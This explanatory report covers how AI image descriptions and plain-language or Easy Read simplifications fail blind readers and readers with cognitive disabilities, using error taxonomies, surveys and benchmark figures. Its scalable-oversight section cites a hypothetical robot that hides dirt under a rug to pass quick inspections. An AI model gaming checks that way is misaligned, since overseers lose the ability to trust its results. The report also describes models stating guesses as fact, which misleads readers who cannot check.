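# Checking AI image descriptions and simplified texts for readers who cannot check them

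## Why the people who depend on these outputs often cannot check them

AI systems now describe images for people who are blind or have low vision, and rewrite difficult documents in easier language for people with intellectual disabilities or other conditions that make reading hard. These readers usually need the AI because the original image or document is little use to them, which also makes the AI's mistakes hard for them to catch. For example, a blind person who gets a wrong caption can't check it by looking at the photo, as a sighted person could.

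### How a description reaches a blind reader

Blind people commonly use a computer or phone through a screen reader, software that speaks the text on the screen or sends it to a braille display. The software cannot read a picture aloud, so web authors attach a written description, called alt text, which sighted visitors normally never see. The screen reader typically says "Image" and then reads the description, as Dakota State University's *Images* explains. If the alt text is missing, the listener may hear the file name instead, according to University of South Florida's *Introduction to Alternative Text for Images*, and the file name can be just a number assigned by the camera.

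The right alt text for an image depends on why the image is there. *Understanding SC 1.1.1 Non-text Content (Level A)*, a guide from the web standards body W3C, asks for text that serves the same purpose as the image. In one of its examples, a travel site and a university both use a picture of the world as a link, and the right alt text is "International Travel" on the travel site and "International Campuses" on the university's. In a news story, a photo of two leaders shaking hands needs little more than their names, while a site about diplomacy might also describe the room and the expressions on their faces. Software can find images without alt text, but Northern Essex Community College's *Creating Image Text Alternatives* points out that judging whether the text is appropriate takes someone who can see the image in its context.

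A description that a blind person requests by phone camera has no such author. The person photographs a tin or a letter, and an app such as Be My AI or Microsoft's Seeing AI returns a description. *It's trained by non-disabled people* (Garg, Morgan and colleagues, 2025) reports a March 2025 survey of 86 blind and low-vision people in the United States who already used AI this way. About three quarters used it at least weekly to identify products such as food and toiletries. The person asking knows the purpose of the description better than any publisher could, but the photo may be blurry, sideways or missing half the label, and the photographer cannot look at it to find out. Google's Guided Vision feature, described in *Gemini Live's camera just became much more useful for accessibility* (Keverenge, 2026), gives spoken directions such as to pan right or step back. These should help with framing,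 but they do not confirm that the resulting description is correct.

Besides AI apps, blind people can use services that connect them with a sighted volunteer or trained agent, but Alharbi, Lor and colleagues (2024) note in *Misfitting With AI* that reaching a human can take time or money. Half of the people Garg and colleagues surveyed used such services at least weekly, but more than half said they would use only AI when personal privacy mattered most. So a sighted person is unlikely to check the images that a blind person most wants to keep private.

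Phones can now also describe images that a publisher has left without alt text. Ghosh (2025), in *New AI and accessibility updates across Android, Chrome and more*, announced that users of TalkBack, Android's screen reader, could ask an AI questions about an image it had described, whether or not the image had alt text. Apple (2026) announced more detailed AI descriptions of photographs, scanned bills and personal records for its own screen reader, VoiceOver. Both phone systems now include AI descriptions and follow-up questions as standard, according to 大塚 (2026), in *ベータ版PC-Talkerに追加されたAI機能*, a post on a Japanese accessibility blog. The publisher never sees these descriptions, and the reader cannot see the image to check them against. Apple adds in a footnote that people should not rely on them in high-risk situations, for navigation, or for diagnosing or treating a medical condition, which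 is sensible advice but hard to follow for someone who is alone and needs to know what a pill bottle says.

### Plain language and Easy Read

Simplification means rewriting a text in easier language while keeping its meaning. It comes in two main formats, and people often confuse them.

Plain language is clear writing for a wide audience. According to the Government of Canada's *The ISO plain language standard*, the international standard defines it as communication whose wording, structure and design are clear enough that intended readers can easily find what they need, understand it and use it. Plain language is most widely used in documents for the general public (ISO, 2023). For example, a tax office uses it when it cuts the jargon from its letters.

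Easy Read, also called Easy-to-Read or Easy Language, is for people who would still struggle with that letter, especially people with intellectual disabilities. *A Human-in/on-the-Loop Framework for Accessible Text Generation* (Moreno and Martínez, 2026) lists its stricter rules, including common words, one idea per sentence and plenty of visual examples. The European guidelines, Inclusion Europe's *Information for all*, date from 2010 and came out of an adult-education project for people with intellectual disabilities. Writers may still use a hard word if they explain it, but they must involve readers. The Belgian Disability Forum's slides, *How to make texts and meetings accessible*, tell writers under the heading "Most Importantly" to ask a person with an intellectual disability whether they understand.

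A language model can produce an image description or a simplified text in seconds. Šveřepa and El Amrani report in *We Want to Understand the World We Live In* that some organizations now use AI to write plain-language documents and that the results "don't always make sense". Readers can notice and complain about nonsense, so a simplification that makes sense but has changed the meaning is a worse problem for this audience.

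### Why fluent wording is no sign of accuracy

A language model writes text one small piece at a time. At each step, it computes which pieces are likely to come next, given all the text so far, and adds one. When it simplifies a document, that text includes the original and the instruction to make it easier to read. A vision-language model works the same way, but an extra component converts the image into numbers, which the model processes along with the words.

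Training on enormous amounts of text makes such a model very good at producing sentences that sound right, even when the photo is bad. If glare hides the dose on a medicine box, the model can still supply one, because boxes like that usually list a dose, and the sentence will read as well as a true one. Content that the source does not support is a fabrication, which many researchers call a hallucination. Omission is the opposite fault, leaving out something in the source that the reader needs. Nothing in the wording shows that it is missing, and a sentence may even read more smoothly without an awkward exception.

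Readers' habits make this worse. Gonzalez Penuela, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *How Multimodal Large Language Models Support Access to Visual Information*, followed 20 blind and low-vision people for two weeks as they used a description app that ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o. They cite earlier research to note that people may trust an answer because it is specific, long and human-sounding. Participants rated the app 3.76 out of 5 for trustworthiness, although it got a fair number of their follow-up questions wrong. The errors were often small, such as a wrong address, a wrong cooking time, or 100mg where the label had 200mg. GPT-4o is an old model, and newer ones may well make fewer such mistakes, but the remaining mistakes would be no easier for users to suspect.

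Descriptions of whole scenes can fail in the same way. The American Foundation for the Blind's *Beyond Alt Text* (2025) gives the invented example of a picture of three people in suits at a funeral, with a caption about people smiling at a party. The caption is fine as English, but someone who has seen the picture would reject it at once.

### An image out of reach, and an original the reader cannot use

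Blind readers and readers with cognitive disabilities both have trouble checking AI output, but for different reasons.

A blind reader cannot compare a description with the image. Alharbi and colleagues interviewed 26 blind people who often used AI description apps, and found errors that were difficult to verify without sight. Many of the usual tools for explaining an image model's output don't help, because they are pictures themselves, such as heatmaps that colour the parts of a photo that most affected the answer. Blind readers can still reason about the words as well as anyone. A description of fresh milk with a use-by date six years ago, for example, will strike them as odd. They can also ask another question or run the photo through a second app, and the extra text can be of some use because they have access to it.

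A reader with a cognitive disability may be unable to check an Easy Read letter even with the original beside it. To notice that the letter has lost a condition, they would have to find the condition in the original, understand it, and then see that the new version lacks it. The simplification was meant to spare them that reading. Printing the original alongside may be worthwhile for a relative or a support worker, but it gives the intended reader a second, difficult document. A written explanation of what the AI changed has the same problem unless it is also easy to read.

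It is less clear how such readers judge new wording. Moreno and Martínez summarize an experiment in which 25 older adults and 25 people with intellectual disabilities judged whether proposed synonyms for difficult words fitted their context. The older adults rejected every candidate 16.6% of the time, and the participants with intellectual disabilities 7.6%. Moreno and Martínez suggest that people with intellectual disabilities may be more flexible. Another possibility is that it is hard to reject a bad substitute for a word you don't know. The figures don't show which explanation is right, because they count acceptances without showing how many of the accepted synonyms were wrong. In the same experiment, participants with little or no schooling had the highest rates of correct acceptance, around 78–80%. This is only weak evidence for flexibility, because anyone who accepts nearly everything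 will also accept most of the good synonyms.

People in both groups vary in how much they can check. The participants in the diary study by Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues ranged from people with no light perception to people with low vision. Someone with low vision who uses a magnifier may see well enough to know that a photo shows a medicine box but not well enough to read the dose, so they can catch a gross error but miss a wrong dose. A person who lost their sight at fifty remembers what traffic lights and banknotes look like, which presumably helps them spot an implausible description, but they still cannot tell what is in a particular photo. A person with a mild intellectual disability may be able to match a date or a sum of money across two versions of a letter and still miss a dropped "unless". Studies also tend to recruit the people best placed to cope. All 20 diary participants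 were experienced users of description apps, and more than 80% of the people in the survey by Garg and colleagues had a bachelor's degree or higher. Newcomers may well find checking harder than these studies suggest.

### Fidelity and comprehension

Suppose a council writes to a resident: "Your bus pass remains valid until 30 June unless you move to another district." An AI simplifies this to "You can use your bus pass until 30 June." The resident reads the simplified version, understands it and can repeat it correctly a week later. In April they move to another district, and the pass stops working.

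The simplification succeeded on comprehension (what a reader correctly understands from the output) but failed on fidelity (the agreement of the output with its source, with nothing important added, changed or left out). The opposite failure is just as easy to produce. For example, "Validity persists to 30 June save upon relocation outside the issuing district" is faithful to its source but useless to a pass holder who cannot understand it.

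The distinction matters because the central safeguard of Easy Read, asking a person with an intellectual disability whether they understand, tests only comprehension. The bus-pass sentence would pass that test despite its missing condition. Readers who see only the new version cannot detect the omission, so a reviewer has to compare the output with the source. But a skilled reviewer is a poor judge of whether the intended reader will follow the text, which is why the guidelines call for testing with those readers. Similarly, a blind person who hears "100mg" can understand the image description completely even if the label shows something else.

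### Scalable oversight

AI safety researchers study a wider version of this difficulty under the name "scalable oversight", which covers methods for supervising AI systems on tasks where the supervisor cannot judge the output unaided. The term comes from *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), a research agenda by Dario Amodei and colleagues, where the main difficulty was that thorough checks take too long to repeat often. In its example, a robot cleans an office. The owner cares about how satisfied they would be after inspecting the office closely for a few hours, but nobody can spend that long on every round of training. The training therefore relies on quicker checks, such as whether any dirt is visible, and a robot can do well on those by hiding the mess under the rug.

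Later work shifted the emphasis from supervisors who lack time to those who lack ability. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) defines the problem as supervising "systems that potentially outperform us on most skills relevant to the task". *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) quotes this definition alongside a version of the older one, and adds that no leading AI lab has been documented using such oversight protocols in production. *Confirmation bias* (2025) describes the aim as letting a weaker system reliably supervise a stronger one, and notes that the proposed techniques differ in what information the systems can access.

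Image description and simplification are a case of this problem in which the reader lacks access to the information. The intended reader is in many ways the natural supervisor, since they know what they need the text for and are affected when it is wrong, but they cannot judge its fidelity unaided. This can happen even if the model is no cleverer than the reader, because it only has to get information out of an image that a blind reader cannot see, or out of a document that a reader with a cognitive disability cannot follow. Bowman and colleagues had in mind systems that outperform their supervisors far more broadly, so the fit with their definition is partial. The 2016 version fits the rest of the situation rather well, because some people can compare the output with its source, but there are far too many descriptions and simplifications for them to check every one. Researchers can also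 use these people's judgments to find out afterwards whether the reader's trust was justified, which they could not do with an AI that outperformed everybody.

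## How AI image descriptions go wrong, and how often

Someone who checks an AI description against its picture only for invented objects will overlook a wrong digit or a missing warning, and these errors can matter much more.

### The kinds of error

The best-known error is fabrication. In the DAISY Consortium's *AI Generated Image Description Myths Tested*, a small trial of three AI services on textbook pictures, one description said a plant was in a garden, which was plausible but not shown in the picture. Another error is misidentification, which means giving the wrong name to something in the picture. For example, in *Evaluating Visual Language Models on Visual Grounding for Visually Impaired People* (2026), a small model called Phi-4 identified an inhaler as an aerosol spray.

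Models also misread text and numbers. LLaVA-7B, another small model in the same tests, made up film titles on DVDs and times on digital clocks. A checker who only confirms that the photo shows a clock won't catch a wrong time, so text and numbers need to be compared character by character.

To find an omission, the checker has to start with the picture and ask what the reader would need from it. *VIABLE* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) sorts the failures of AI assistance for blind people into 12 types, one of which is leaving out visible evidence. In one of its examples, the answer leaves out a seating area and wrongly states that the path is safe.

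Unwarranted certainty means stating as fact something that cannot be determined from the picture. The app in the diary study by Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues sometimes refused to read private letters, yet it gave confident answers about unreadable text. Such an answer may be right, but the reader isn't told that it is a guess.

An accurate description can also miss the image's purpose on the page. In the DAISY trial, the publisher's alt text for a photo of a toad mentions bright green spots, but one AI version was "A green toad sits on a concrete surface." On a page about skin patterns, the spots would be the reason for the photo. The testers had given the services no surrounding text from which to determine that purpose. *Beyond Visual Perception* (Xie, Yu and colleagues, 2025) reports a related complaint from users of Be My AI, who sometimes got a general account of a scene when they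 wanted to know about one particular thing in it.

These kinds of error overlap. If a description of a blurry label includes a made-up dose, that is a misreading, a fabrication and unwarranted certainty. It doesn't much matter what a checker calls the error, as long as they catch it.

### A medicine packet, claim by claim

Suppose a woman with a stomach ulcer finds some painkillers in a drawer and photographs the box to find out whether she can take them. The photo shows a white box with a red stripe and the words "Ibuprofen 400 mg", "24 tablets" and "Do not take if you have a stomach ulcer". Glare hides the expiry date, and a tube of antiseptic cream lies beside the box. Her app returns this description:

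"A white box with a red stripe, containing 24 ibuprofen tablets of 200 mg. They expire in March 2028. Next to the box are a tube of toothpaste and a glass of water."

A checker would break the description into claims and compare each one with the photo.

| Claim in the description | What the photo shows | Mark |
|---|---|---|
| White box with a red stripe | The same | Supported |
| 24 ibuprofen tablets | The same | Supported |
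| 200 mg | 400 mg | Unsupported: misread number |
| Expire in March 2028 | Glare over the date | Unsupported: unwarranted certainty |
| Tube of toothpaste | Tube of antiseptic cream | Unsupported: misidentification |
| Glass of water | No glass | Unsupported: fabrication |
| (nothing) | Warning about stomach ulcers | Missing: omission |

Only two of the six claims are supported, but a checker who asked only whether the app had recognised the medicine would pass this description. Some of the unsupported claims matter much more than others. The claim about the glass of water is harmless, but someone who wants 400 mg and trusts the stated strength will take two tablets and get 800 mg. The expiry date is unsupported even if it is right, because nobody can read it in the photo.

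The woman needed only the ulcer warning. Correcting the four unsupported claims would make the description true, but it still wouldn't answer her question. If the same photo ran in a news story about a faulty batch, its alt text would need the batch number instead.

### What blind users report

Garg and colleagues surveyed 86 blind and low-vision people about how often they met various errors when AI described products, on a scale from 1 (never) to 6 (very frequently). Participants rated accurate descriptions that lacked critical information as the most frequent problem, with an average of 3.82. Partly correct descriptions averaged 3.32, inaccurate ones 3.24, extra false details 3.01, and completely made-up descriptions 2.66.

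The missing information was often a single specific detail. One respondent wanted the colour of a lipstick and got every other detail on the packaging. Another learned that a tin held beans but not which kind. The ranking includes only errors that respondents noticed. Someone who wants a lipstick colour notices when it is missing but might not notice a false detail, so fabrications are probably more common than these averages suggest.

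Respondents blamed bad framing and blur most for poor descriptions. Two thirds of those who answered the question said taking a good photo was the hardest part, and most people needed two or three attempts. Even so, 39 of the 86 said they would mostly or almost always rely on AI alone to read a medication label, although several of the apps warn against it.

### The test on 1,859 product photographs

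To measure how much photo quality matters, Garg and colleagues used VizWiz, a large collection of photos taken by blind people. From 23,431 images, they kept those that contained text and that at least three of five paid online workers could describe. They then selected photos that nearly all the workers considered free of flaws, and photos in which nearly all saw a problem such as blur, bad framing or rotation. Finally, they kept only photos of a single identifiable product, which left 729 clean photos and 1,130 flawed ones.

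Four researchers labelled the photos by product, brand and variety, such as kidney beans (product), Great Value (brand) and light red (variety). A second researcher confirmed every label, and the team dropped any photo they could not agree on. Labelling the flawed photos took the team more than three months.

The team then gave four models the same instructions and judged all 7,436 resulting descriptions by hand, without knowing which model had written which. They did this because automatic scores mostly compare wording, so a description with a serious error can still score well. A description had to get the product, brand and variety right. The team ignored spelling slips but counted mistakes such as calling a 12-ounce can a 12-pack.

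| Photos | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Llama 3.2 90B | Molmo 72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean (729) | 98.5% | 95.7% | 86.1% | 86.8% |
| Flawed, all (1,130) | 74.9% | 71.7% | 44.1% | 36.1% |
| One flaw (460) | 82.8% | 78.7% | 55.7% | 48.3% |
| Several flaws (670) | 69.4% | 66.9% | 36.1% | 27.8% |

The best model, GPT-4.1, fell from 98% accuracy on clean photos to 75% on flawed ones and 69% on those with more than one flaw. Nearly 60% of the flawed photos had more than one. Blur reduced accuracy the most overall. In the team's statistical analysis, it cut the odds of a correct answer by 88%, which would lower accuracy from 98% (odds of about 50 to 1) to about 85% (6 to 1).

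Small differences in a photo could determine whether a model described a product correctly. All four models failed on a blurry, sideways box of Mucinex, a cough medicine, when half of the "M" was out of the frame. Three of the four got it right in another photo, where the camera had moved slightly and the whole letter was in view. When the frame cut off the name on a 12-pack of Sprite Zero, GPT-4.1 described Dr Pepper and the other three described Pepsi. None of them mentioned that the brand was out of view.

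These percentages don't transfer directly to daily use. The researchers left out photos that people couldn't identify, which would presumably have been harder for the models, and photos with only mild flaws, which would have been easier. The test also doesn't cover expiry dates or ingredient lists, which blind users want, because the researchers could not reliably mark them.

### Why partly correct answers are the most dangerous

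Some of the errors in the survey were absurd, such as an app identifying a pair of boots as food, or green beans as spark plugs. Someone who has just put away the shopping won't believe that a tin of beans contains spark plugs. Partly correct descriptions are more believable, such as frozen shrimp described as frozen chicken, or garlic powder described as turmeric, because the correct part fits what the person can feel and remember.

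One respondent's app described tinned pears as tinned peaches. Her husband is very allergic to peaches, so the opposite mistake could have made him seriously ill.

Poor photos tend to produce this sort of answer. Garg and colleagues noticed that models could often still recognise large brand lettering in a blurred or rotated photo, but not the fine print. The flavour, the ingredients and the strength of a medicine are usually in smaller type, so a model can easily get the brand right, which is reassuring, but make mistakes in the details that are more likely to cause harm.

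Nobody in this research counted injuries, so the claim that these errors are the most dangerous rests on that reasoning and on respondents' stories. A completely wrong medicine name can do just as much harm if the reader believes it. Some respondents caught such errors, one of them because they knew they had never had the medicine named. Some failures in the product test were also probably harmless. For example, a description of Lemonhead sweets failed under the strict marking because it left out "& Friends" and "chewy".

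### What is known about newer models

GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash date from 2025, and much stronger models have replaced them. *A Systematic Survey on Image Description Techniques for STEM Domains* (2026) cites an older test in which 81 of 100 captions by one commercial model contained a factual inaccuracy, but such figures are now out of date. Nobody seems to have repeated the product test with the leading models of late 2026, so current error rates on blind people's own photos are uncertain. Measurements from 2026 on other kinds of image give some idea of what remains difficult.

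Charts are the best-studied type of image. In *Chart-Supported or Model-Supplied?*, Eliza and Rahman (2026) had GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Llama 4 Scout describe 102 charts for blind readers and label each claim by its basis. For 76 of the charts, the researchers could compare numbers with reference data. Of 4,210 numbers in claims that the models had labelled as directly supported, 77.5% matched within a small margin for rounding. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.5 Flash each reached about 79%, and Llama 4 Scout reached 71%.

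That is a poor result, especially as half of the runs supplied a data table or other text version of the chart. But it is only a rough measure of accuracy, because a matching number can still belong to the wrong bar, and a correct number can fail to match if the chart leaves out some rows of its source table. The models also added a lot of interpretation. In the part of each description about real-world significance, they labelled 73.9% of their own claims as relying on outside knowledge. Those claims may well be true, but a blind reader who doesn't hear the labels cannot tell which claims come from the chart.

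*How Do VLMs Behave When Blind or Misled?* (Oamen, Osei and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on 250 charts from scientific papers. It scored descriptions out of 100, deducting points for errors and omissions. GPT-5.2 came first with 91.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro second with 90.2. The most common error was attaching a label to the wrong part of the chart. Rotating the chart lowered the eight models' scores by 19.4 points on average, so Garg and colleagues' finding about rotated products seems to hold for newer models and for charts.

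The researchers then blurred a label that nobody could work out from the rest of the chart, and asked the models about it. GPT-5.2 made up an answer in 96% of cases. In one chart, where the hidden label was "Academic Funding", it answered "Customer Support", a category that appeared nowhere in the figure. Gemini 3.1 Pro expressed uncertainty in 71% of cases, and no other model did so in more than 19%. Two models with almost the same score for description can therefore behave very differently when a label is unreadable, and blind people often photograph unreadable labels without knowing it.

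Other tests also suggest that models are bad at judging when to decline. *Seeing Isn't Knowing* (2026) asked models about scenes in which something hid what they needed to see. A dependable model would refuse most of the unanswerable questions and few of the others. No model tested both refused more than 55% of the unanswerable questions and was right in more than 55% of its refusals.

Newer models also still misjudge what is happening in a picture. GPT-6 Astra, the strongest model tested on *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026), scored 53.6% on 522 visual reasoning tasks, such as working out whether a seated musician could reach out and touch the director. These tasks are much harder than naming a tin of beans, so the score does not imply a 46% error rate for image descriptions. But a person who asks an app about a scene may want to know who is next to whom, and a fluent answer can be wrong about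 that.

Human describers make mistakes too. In *How University Disability Services Professionals Write Image Descriptions for HCI Figures* (2026), experts rated the accuracy of alt text for research figures at an average of 3.73 when people wrote it alone and 4.27 when they worked with AI. These ratings don't count errors, but they are a good reason not to compare AI with a human who never makes mistakes.

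### Why one overall error rate misleads

The diary study by Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues shows that accuracy figures for the same app can differ widely depending on what is measured. The app, which used GPT-4o in late 2024, first gave a one-sentence description of each photo, and 91.8% of these descriptions contained no fabrication. But this score didn't penalise omissions, and a single sentence leaves out a lot. Participants asked follow-up questions about 68% of their photos. Of the 549 questions that could be answered from the photo, the app answered 56.6% fully correctly, while 22.2% of the answers contained false information. Most of the rest were refusals or partial answers.

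The 22.2% is an average over very different tasks. The app correctly answered 77.1% of questions about visual features, such as the colour of a shirt, but 34.6% of its responses contained false information when people asked it to read text or graphics. The risk to users differs considerably depending on whether they mostly ask about clothes or medicine labels.

The mix of clean and flawed photos matters just as much. GPT-4.1 was right on 84% of all 1,859 product photos, but it would have been right on 96% if nine in ten had been clean, and on 77% if only one in ten had been.

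Averages can hide a weak spot in the newest models too. In *CueClash* (2026), a test of how well models judge where things are in a scene, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 85.7% overall, but 96.3% on one half of the questions and 75.0% on the other. Error rates also vary between models and settings. *Orientation Reading by Production Vision-Language Models on Optotype Charts* (2026) gave four commercial models identical eye charts and asked which way the symbols pointed. In their fast modes, accuracy ranged from 43.0% for Gemini to 97.0% for GPT. In the slower "thinking" modes, Grok rose from 64.1% to 96.6%, while GPT fell to 93.3%. When an app changes its model or setting, its error rate may therefore change without its users knowing.

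An error rate also depends on whether it counts claims or whole descriptions. Suppose 95% of the claims in an AI's descriptions are correct, and each description makes ten claims. If errors occur at random, only about 60% of the descriptions will be entirely correct (0.95^10). A developer could truthfully advertise a 5% error rate while about 40% of descriptions contained an error. In practice, errors tend to cluster in bad photos, so more descriptions would be free of errors, but some of the others would contain several.

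## How AI simplifications change meaning, and how often

A good simplification leaves out parts of the source and adds things that aren't in it. A checker therefore can't mark every difference as an error, as they could when checking a copy. They have to decide which changes help the reader and which mislead.

### Changes that a simplification needs

*Lessons from the TREC Plain Language Adaptation of Biomedical Abstracts (PLABA) track* (Ondov, Xia and colleagues, 2025) describes five ways to handle a difficult medical term: replace it with a common word, explain it, use a broader term, give an example or leave it out. "Duodenum" has no everyday equivalent, so a writer who needs the word has to explain it. A "nucleic acid amplification test" can become a "lab test" if the type of test doesn't matter. Explaining "duodenum" adds information and using the broader term for the test removes some,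 but both help the reader.

Human writers seem to add more than AI models do when they simplify a text. Githinji, Melliou and colleagues (2025) compared simplified versions of biomedical abstracts in *An Architectural Advantage of the Instruction-Tuned LLM in Containing the Readability-Accuracy Tension*. The human experts' versions averaged 109% of the original word count, and those by two fairly small language models averaged about 84%. Explanations take up space, so the models were probably explaining less, leaving out more, or both, although a shorter version may still contain everything the reader needs if it only cuts wordy phrases.

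### Insertions, deletions and substitutions

A widely used scheme from *Evaluating Factuality in Text Simplification* (Devaraj, Sheffield and colleagues, 2022) sorts these changes into three types. An insertion adds information that is not in the original, a deletion removes information, and a substitution changes the meaning of information. For example, if a shelter has 100 cats and 200 dogs in the original but has 200 cats in the simplified sentence, that is a substitution.

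Each simplified sentence gets a separate severity level for each kind of change. Level 0 means no change or a trivial one, level 1 means a real change that preserves the main idea, and level 2 means the main idea is lost. Gibberish, which older models produced quite often, has its own label.

Many substitutions make a claim stronger. In *PERCS*, Salvi, Chawla and colleagues (2025) had two physicians correct 2,000 medical summaries written by GPT-4. Their guide to errors includes a treatment that "may help" becoming a "proven cure", and "FDA allowed" becoming "FDA approved". Other substitutions replace a term with easier words that mean something different. On the publishing blog *The Scholarly Kitchen*, Thakur describes asking GPT-4 to simplify ten reviewers' comments on finance papers, with one version of the request mentioning cognitive accessibility. The model changed "bounded rationality",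 which means making decisions with limited time or information, to "limited thinking ability". The new phrase is wrong, and some readers with cognitive disabilities might well find it insulting.

Deleting a few words can change a rule. Devaraj and colleagues give the example of a licence that lets people add short passages to a list of cover texts "in the Modified Version" of a document. The simplified sentence drops those four words, so it seems to allow the same additions to the unmodified version, which the licence implicitly forbids. The simplified sentence came from a standard collection of simplified texts that researchers use to train models, so a model could learn to make similar deletions.

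Counting deletions doesn't show how many of them are harmful. Devaraj and colleagues had online workers compare sentences from news stories with versions that professional editors had rewritten for the easiest of four reading levels. The workers found a level 2 deletion in 42.9% of the sentences. That figure overstates the harm, because the workers saw one sentence at a time, so anything an editor had moved to the next sentence counted as deleted. The editors presumably also cut some details on purpose. A model called T5, trained on the same stories, had a level 2 deletion in 26.9% of its sentences, but the lower rate doesn't show that its simplifications were better.

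### A benefits letter with its exception missing

To tell harmful changes from useful ones, a checker also has to know what matters to the reader. *Resource for Error Analysis in Text Simplification* (Vendeville, Ermakova and De Loor, 2025) includes this in its definitions, which treat a text as a set of facts. Let S be the facts in the source, G the facts in the simplification, and I the facts that are important for the purpose of the simplification. Lost content is then (S ∩ I) \ G, the important facts in the source that are missing from the simplification. Leaving out a fact that is in S but not in I is fine.

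Suppose a benefits office sends this letter:

"We are reviewing your entitlement to housing benefit under regulation 12. Complete the enclosed form and return it by 14 March. If your form is late, we may suspend your payments. If you are in hospital on 14 March, you have until 28 days after you leave to return the form."

An AI simplifies it:

"We are checking your housing benefit. Housing benefit is money that helps you pay your rent. Please fill in the form that came with this letter. Send the form back by 14 March. If your form is late, we may pause your payments."

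The new letter reads well, and none of its sentences is false. Suppose a woman who gets housing benefit breaks her hip on 5 March and stays in hospital until 2 April. A relative brings her the simplified letter on 20 March. She understands it, sees that she has missed the date, and doesn't fill in the form. In fact she has until 30 April. If she does nothing by then, the office may suspend the payments that the exception was meant to protect.

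The table applies the definitions to this letter. The last three examples are sentences that the AI could have added.

| Kind of change | Definition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Useful cut | In the source, not important, left out | "Under regulation 12" |
| Lost content | In the source, important, left out | The exception for people in hospital |
| Useful explanation | Not in the source, important, added | Housing benefit helps to pay rent |
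| Unneeded addition | Not in the source, not important, added | "Many people get housing benefit." |
| Contradiction of the source | Conflicts with a fact in the source | "People in hospital must also reply by 14 March." |
| False general claim | False, but doesn't conflict with the source | "Housing benefit is a loan." |

A checker can find a contradiction by comparing the two letters, but has to know about housing benefit or look it up to tell whether it is a loan, because that information isn't in the original. The checker also needs outside knowledge to confirm the explanation about rent, which is correct even though the original doesn't support it. An explanation in a simplification is therefore not a fabrication just because the source doesn't support it.

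Some additions are hard to classify even with these definitions. If the AI had added "You can also email the form", someone would have to ask the office whether that was true before classifying the addition as useful or harmful.

The scheme also leaves open who decides what is important. The hospital exception doesn't matter to most people who get the letter, but if the office simplifies the letter once for thousands of claimants, the set I has to include every fact that could matter to any of them. Someone simplifying the letter for one person could safely drop the exception if that person is at home and likely to stay there, but an AI app usually won't have that information.

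The severity levels from Devaraj and colleagues can also make this omission look mild. The letter's main idea is that the reader must return a form by 14 March, and the simplified version keeps it. A rater could reasonably choose level 1, even though the mistake might leave someone without money for rent.

### Errors in simplifications from 2023 and 2024

Vendeville and colleagues used their definitions to check sentences from scientific abstracts that language models had simplified for a 2024 competition. Ten annotators made 2,659 annotations, and a sentence could have several errors.

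| Error | Share of annotations |
|---|---|
| Lost content | 19.6% |
| Out-of-scope addition | 15.7% |
| Contradiction of the source | 13.5% |
| Overgeneralization | 11.5% |
| False general claim | 0.9% |

These models rarely made false claims about the world, but they often left out or distorted what the source said. The top row probably undercounts dropped conditions, because the annotation guide also lists them under overgeneralization. The guide's example for both errors is a study finding that aspirin reduced the risk of heart attack in patients over 50 but not in younger people, simplified to "It reduces the risk of heart attack."

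The percentages are rough, because the annotators often disagreed. Five of them labelled the same 104 examples. Their agreement on errors of information, such as contradictions and false claims, was barely better than chance (a kappa of 0.02, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). They agreed somewhat more on errors of simplification, such as lost content (0.26). If trained people who can see both texts disagree this much, a precise error rate from any one study deserves some suspicion.

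Another way to measure lost meaning is to test what people learn from the simplified text. In *Do Text Simplification Systems Preserve Meaning?*, Agrawal and Carpuat (2023) took 60 passages from news articles, each with three multiple-choice questions. They recruited 112 native English speakers to read the original, a version simplified by a person, or a version from one of nine AI systems. Each question had four possible answers and a fifth option for when the passage didn't support any of them.

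Readers of the original answered 78.3% of the questions correctly, and readers of the human simplification 77.2%. For readers of AI simplifications, the figure was 76.1% with the best system, 74.4% with ChatGPT (then running on GPT-3.5), and 20.5% with the worst system. Readers marked at least 14% of the questions as unanswerable even with the best systems, but they also marked 12–14% as unanswerable with the texts written by people, usually because the question required a difficult inference. The best systems of 2023 therefore lost little of the information needed to answer these questions.

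The test depends heavily on which questions the researchers ask. Readers of the simplified benefits letter who were asked when the form is due would answer "14 March" and get full marks. Only a question about people in hospital would reveal the missing exception, and whoever writes that question must already know about it.

### The plain-language tests at TREC

The largest set of expert ratings comes from the Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), an annual series of shared tests for language technology. In 2023 and 2024, Ondov and colleagues invited teams to rewrite abstracts of medical research for the general public, sentence by sentence. Hired experts gave each rewritten sentence one of three ratings, which the organizers converted to 0, 50 or 100 and averaged. The scores are therefore not percentages of correct sentences. A system could score 85 for completeness if 85% of its sentences were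 complete and the rest got the lowest rating, or if 70% were complete and the rest partly complete.

In 2023, the experts rated versions by AI systems and by people without knowing which were which. They rated accuracy and completeness on three sentences from each of 40 abstracts. The best AI system, which used a version of GPT-3.5, scored 98.7 for completeness and 96.6 for faithfulness to the source. The four human versions averaged 96.2 and 96.3 on the same measures. The human versions were simpler on average, but people also made mistakes. Two of the four scored lower than the best AI system on both measures.

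The same GPT-3.5 system also produced one of the worst fabrications the organizers reported. It received the abstract one sentence at a time, and at the second sentence it kept going and invented the rest of the study, including numerical results that were consistent with each other. A system with a high average score can still occasionally fail this badly.

In the larger 2024 test, experts rated every sentence of 400 abstracts for each of 19 entries. Eighteen of the 19 scored lower for completeness than for accuracy, with averages of 84.8 and 90.6. These systems seem to have been better at avoiding false statements than at keeping information. However, the experts were asked whether the output minimized information loss, so useful cuts could lower the score as well as harmful ones. The gap doesn't show how many readers would have missed something they needed.

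Some entries were accurate mainly because they changed little. The most accurate and complete entry, from a small older model called BART, scored 97.7 for accuracy and 94.7 for completeness, but only 48.8 for simplicity. The best entry overall used GPT-4o and scored 92.3 for simplicity and 93.1 for accuracy, but 81.2 for completeness. Across all the entries, simplicity was not closely related to the other scores, so a simple text doesn't have to be incomplete. But a developer who reports only accuracy can get a good score with a text that the intended readers can't follow.

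### Simple definitions of words with several meanings

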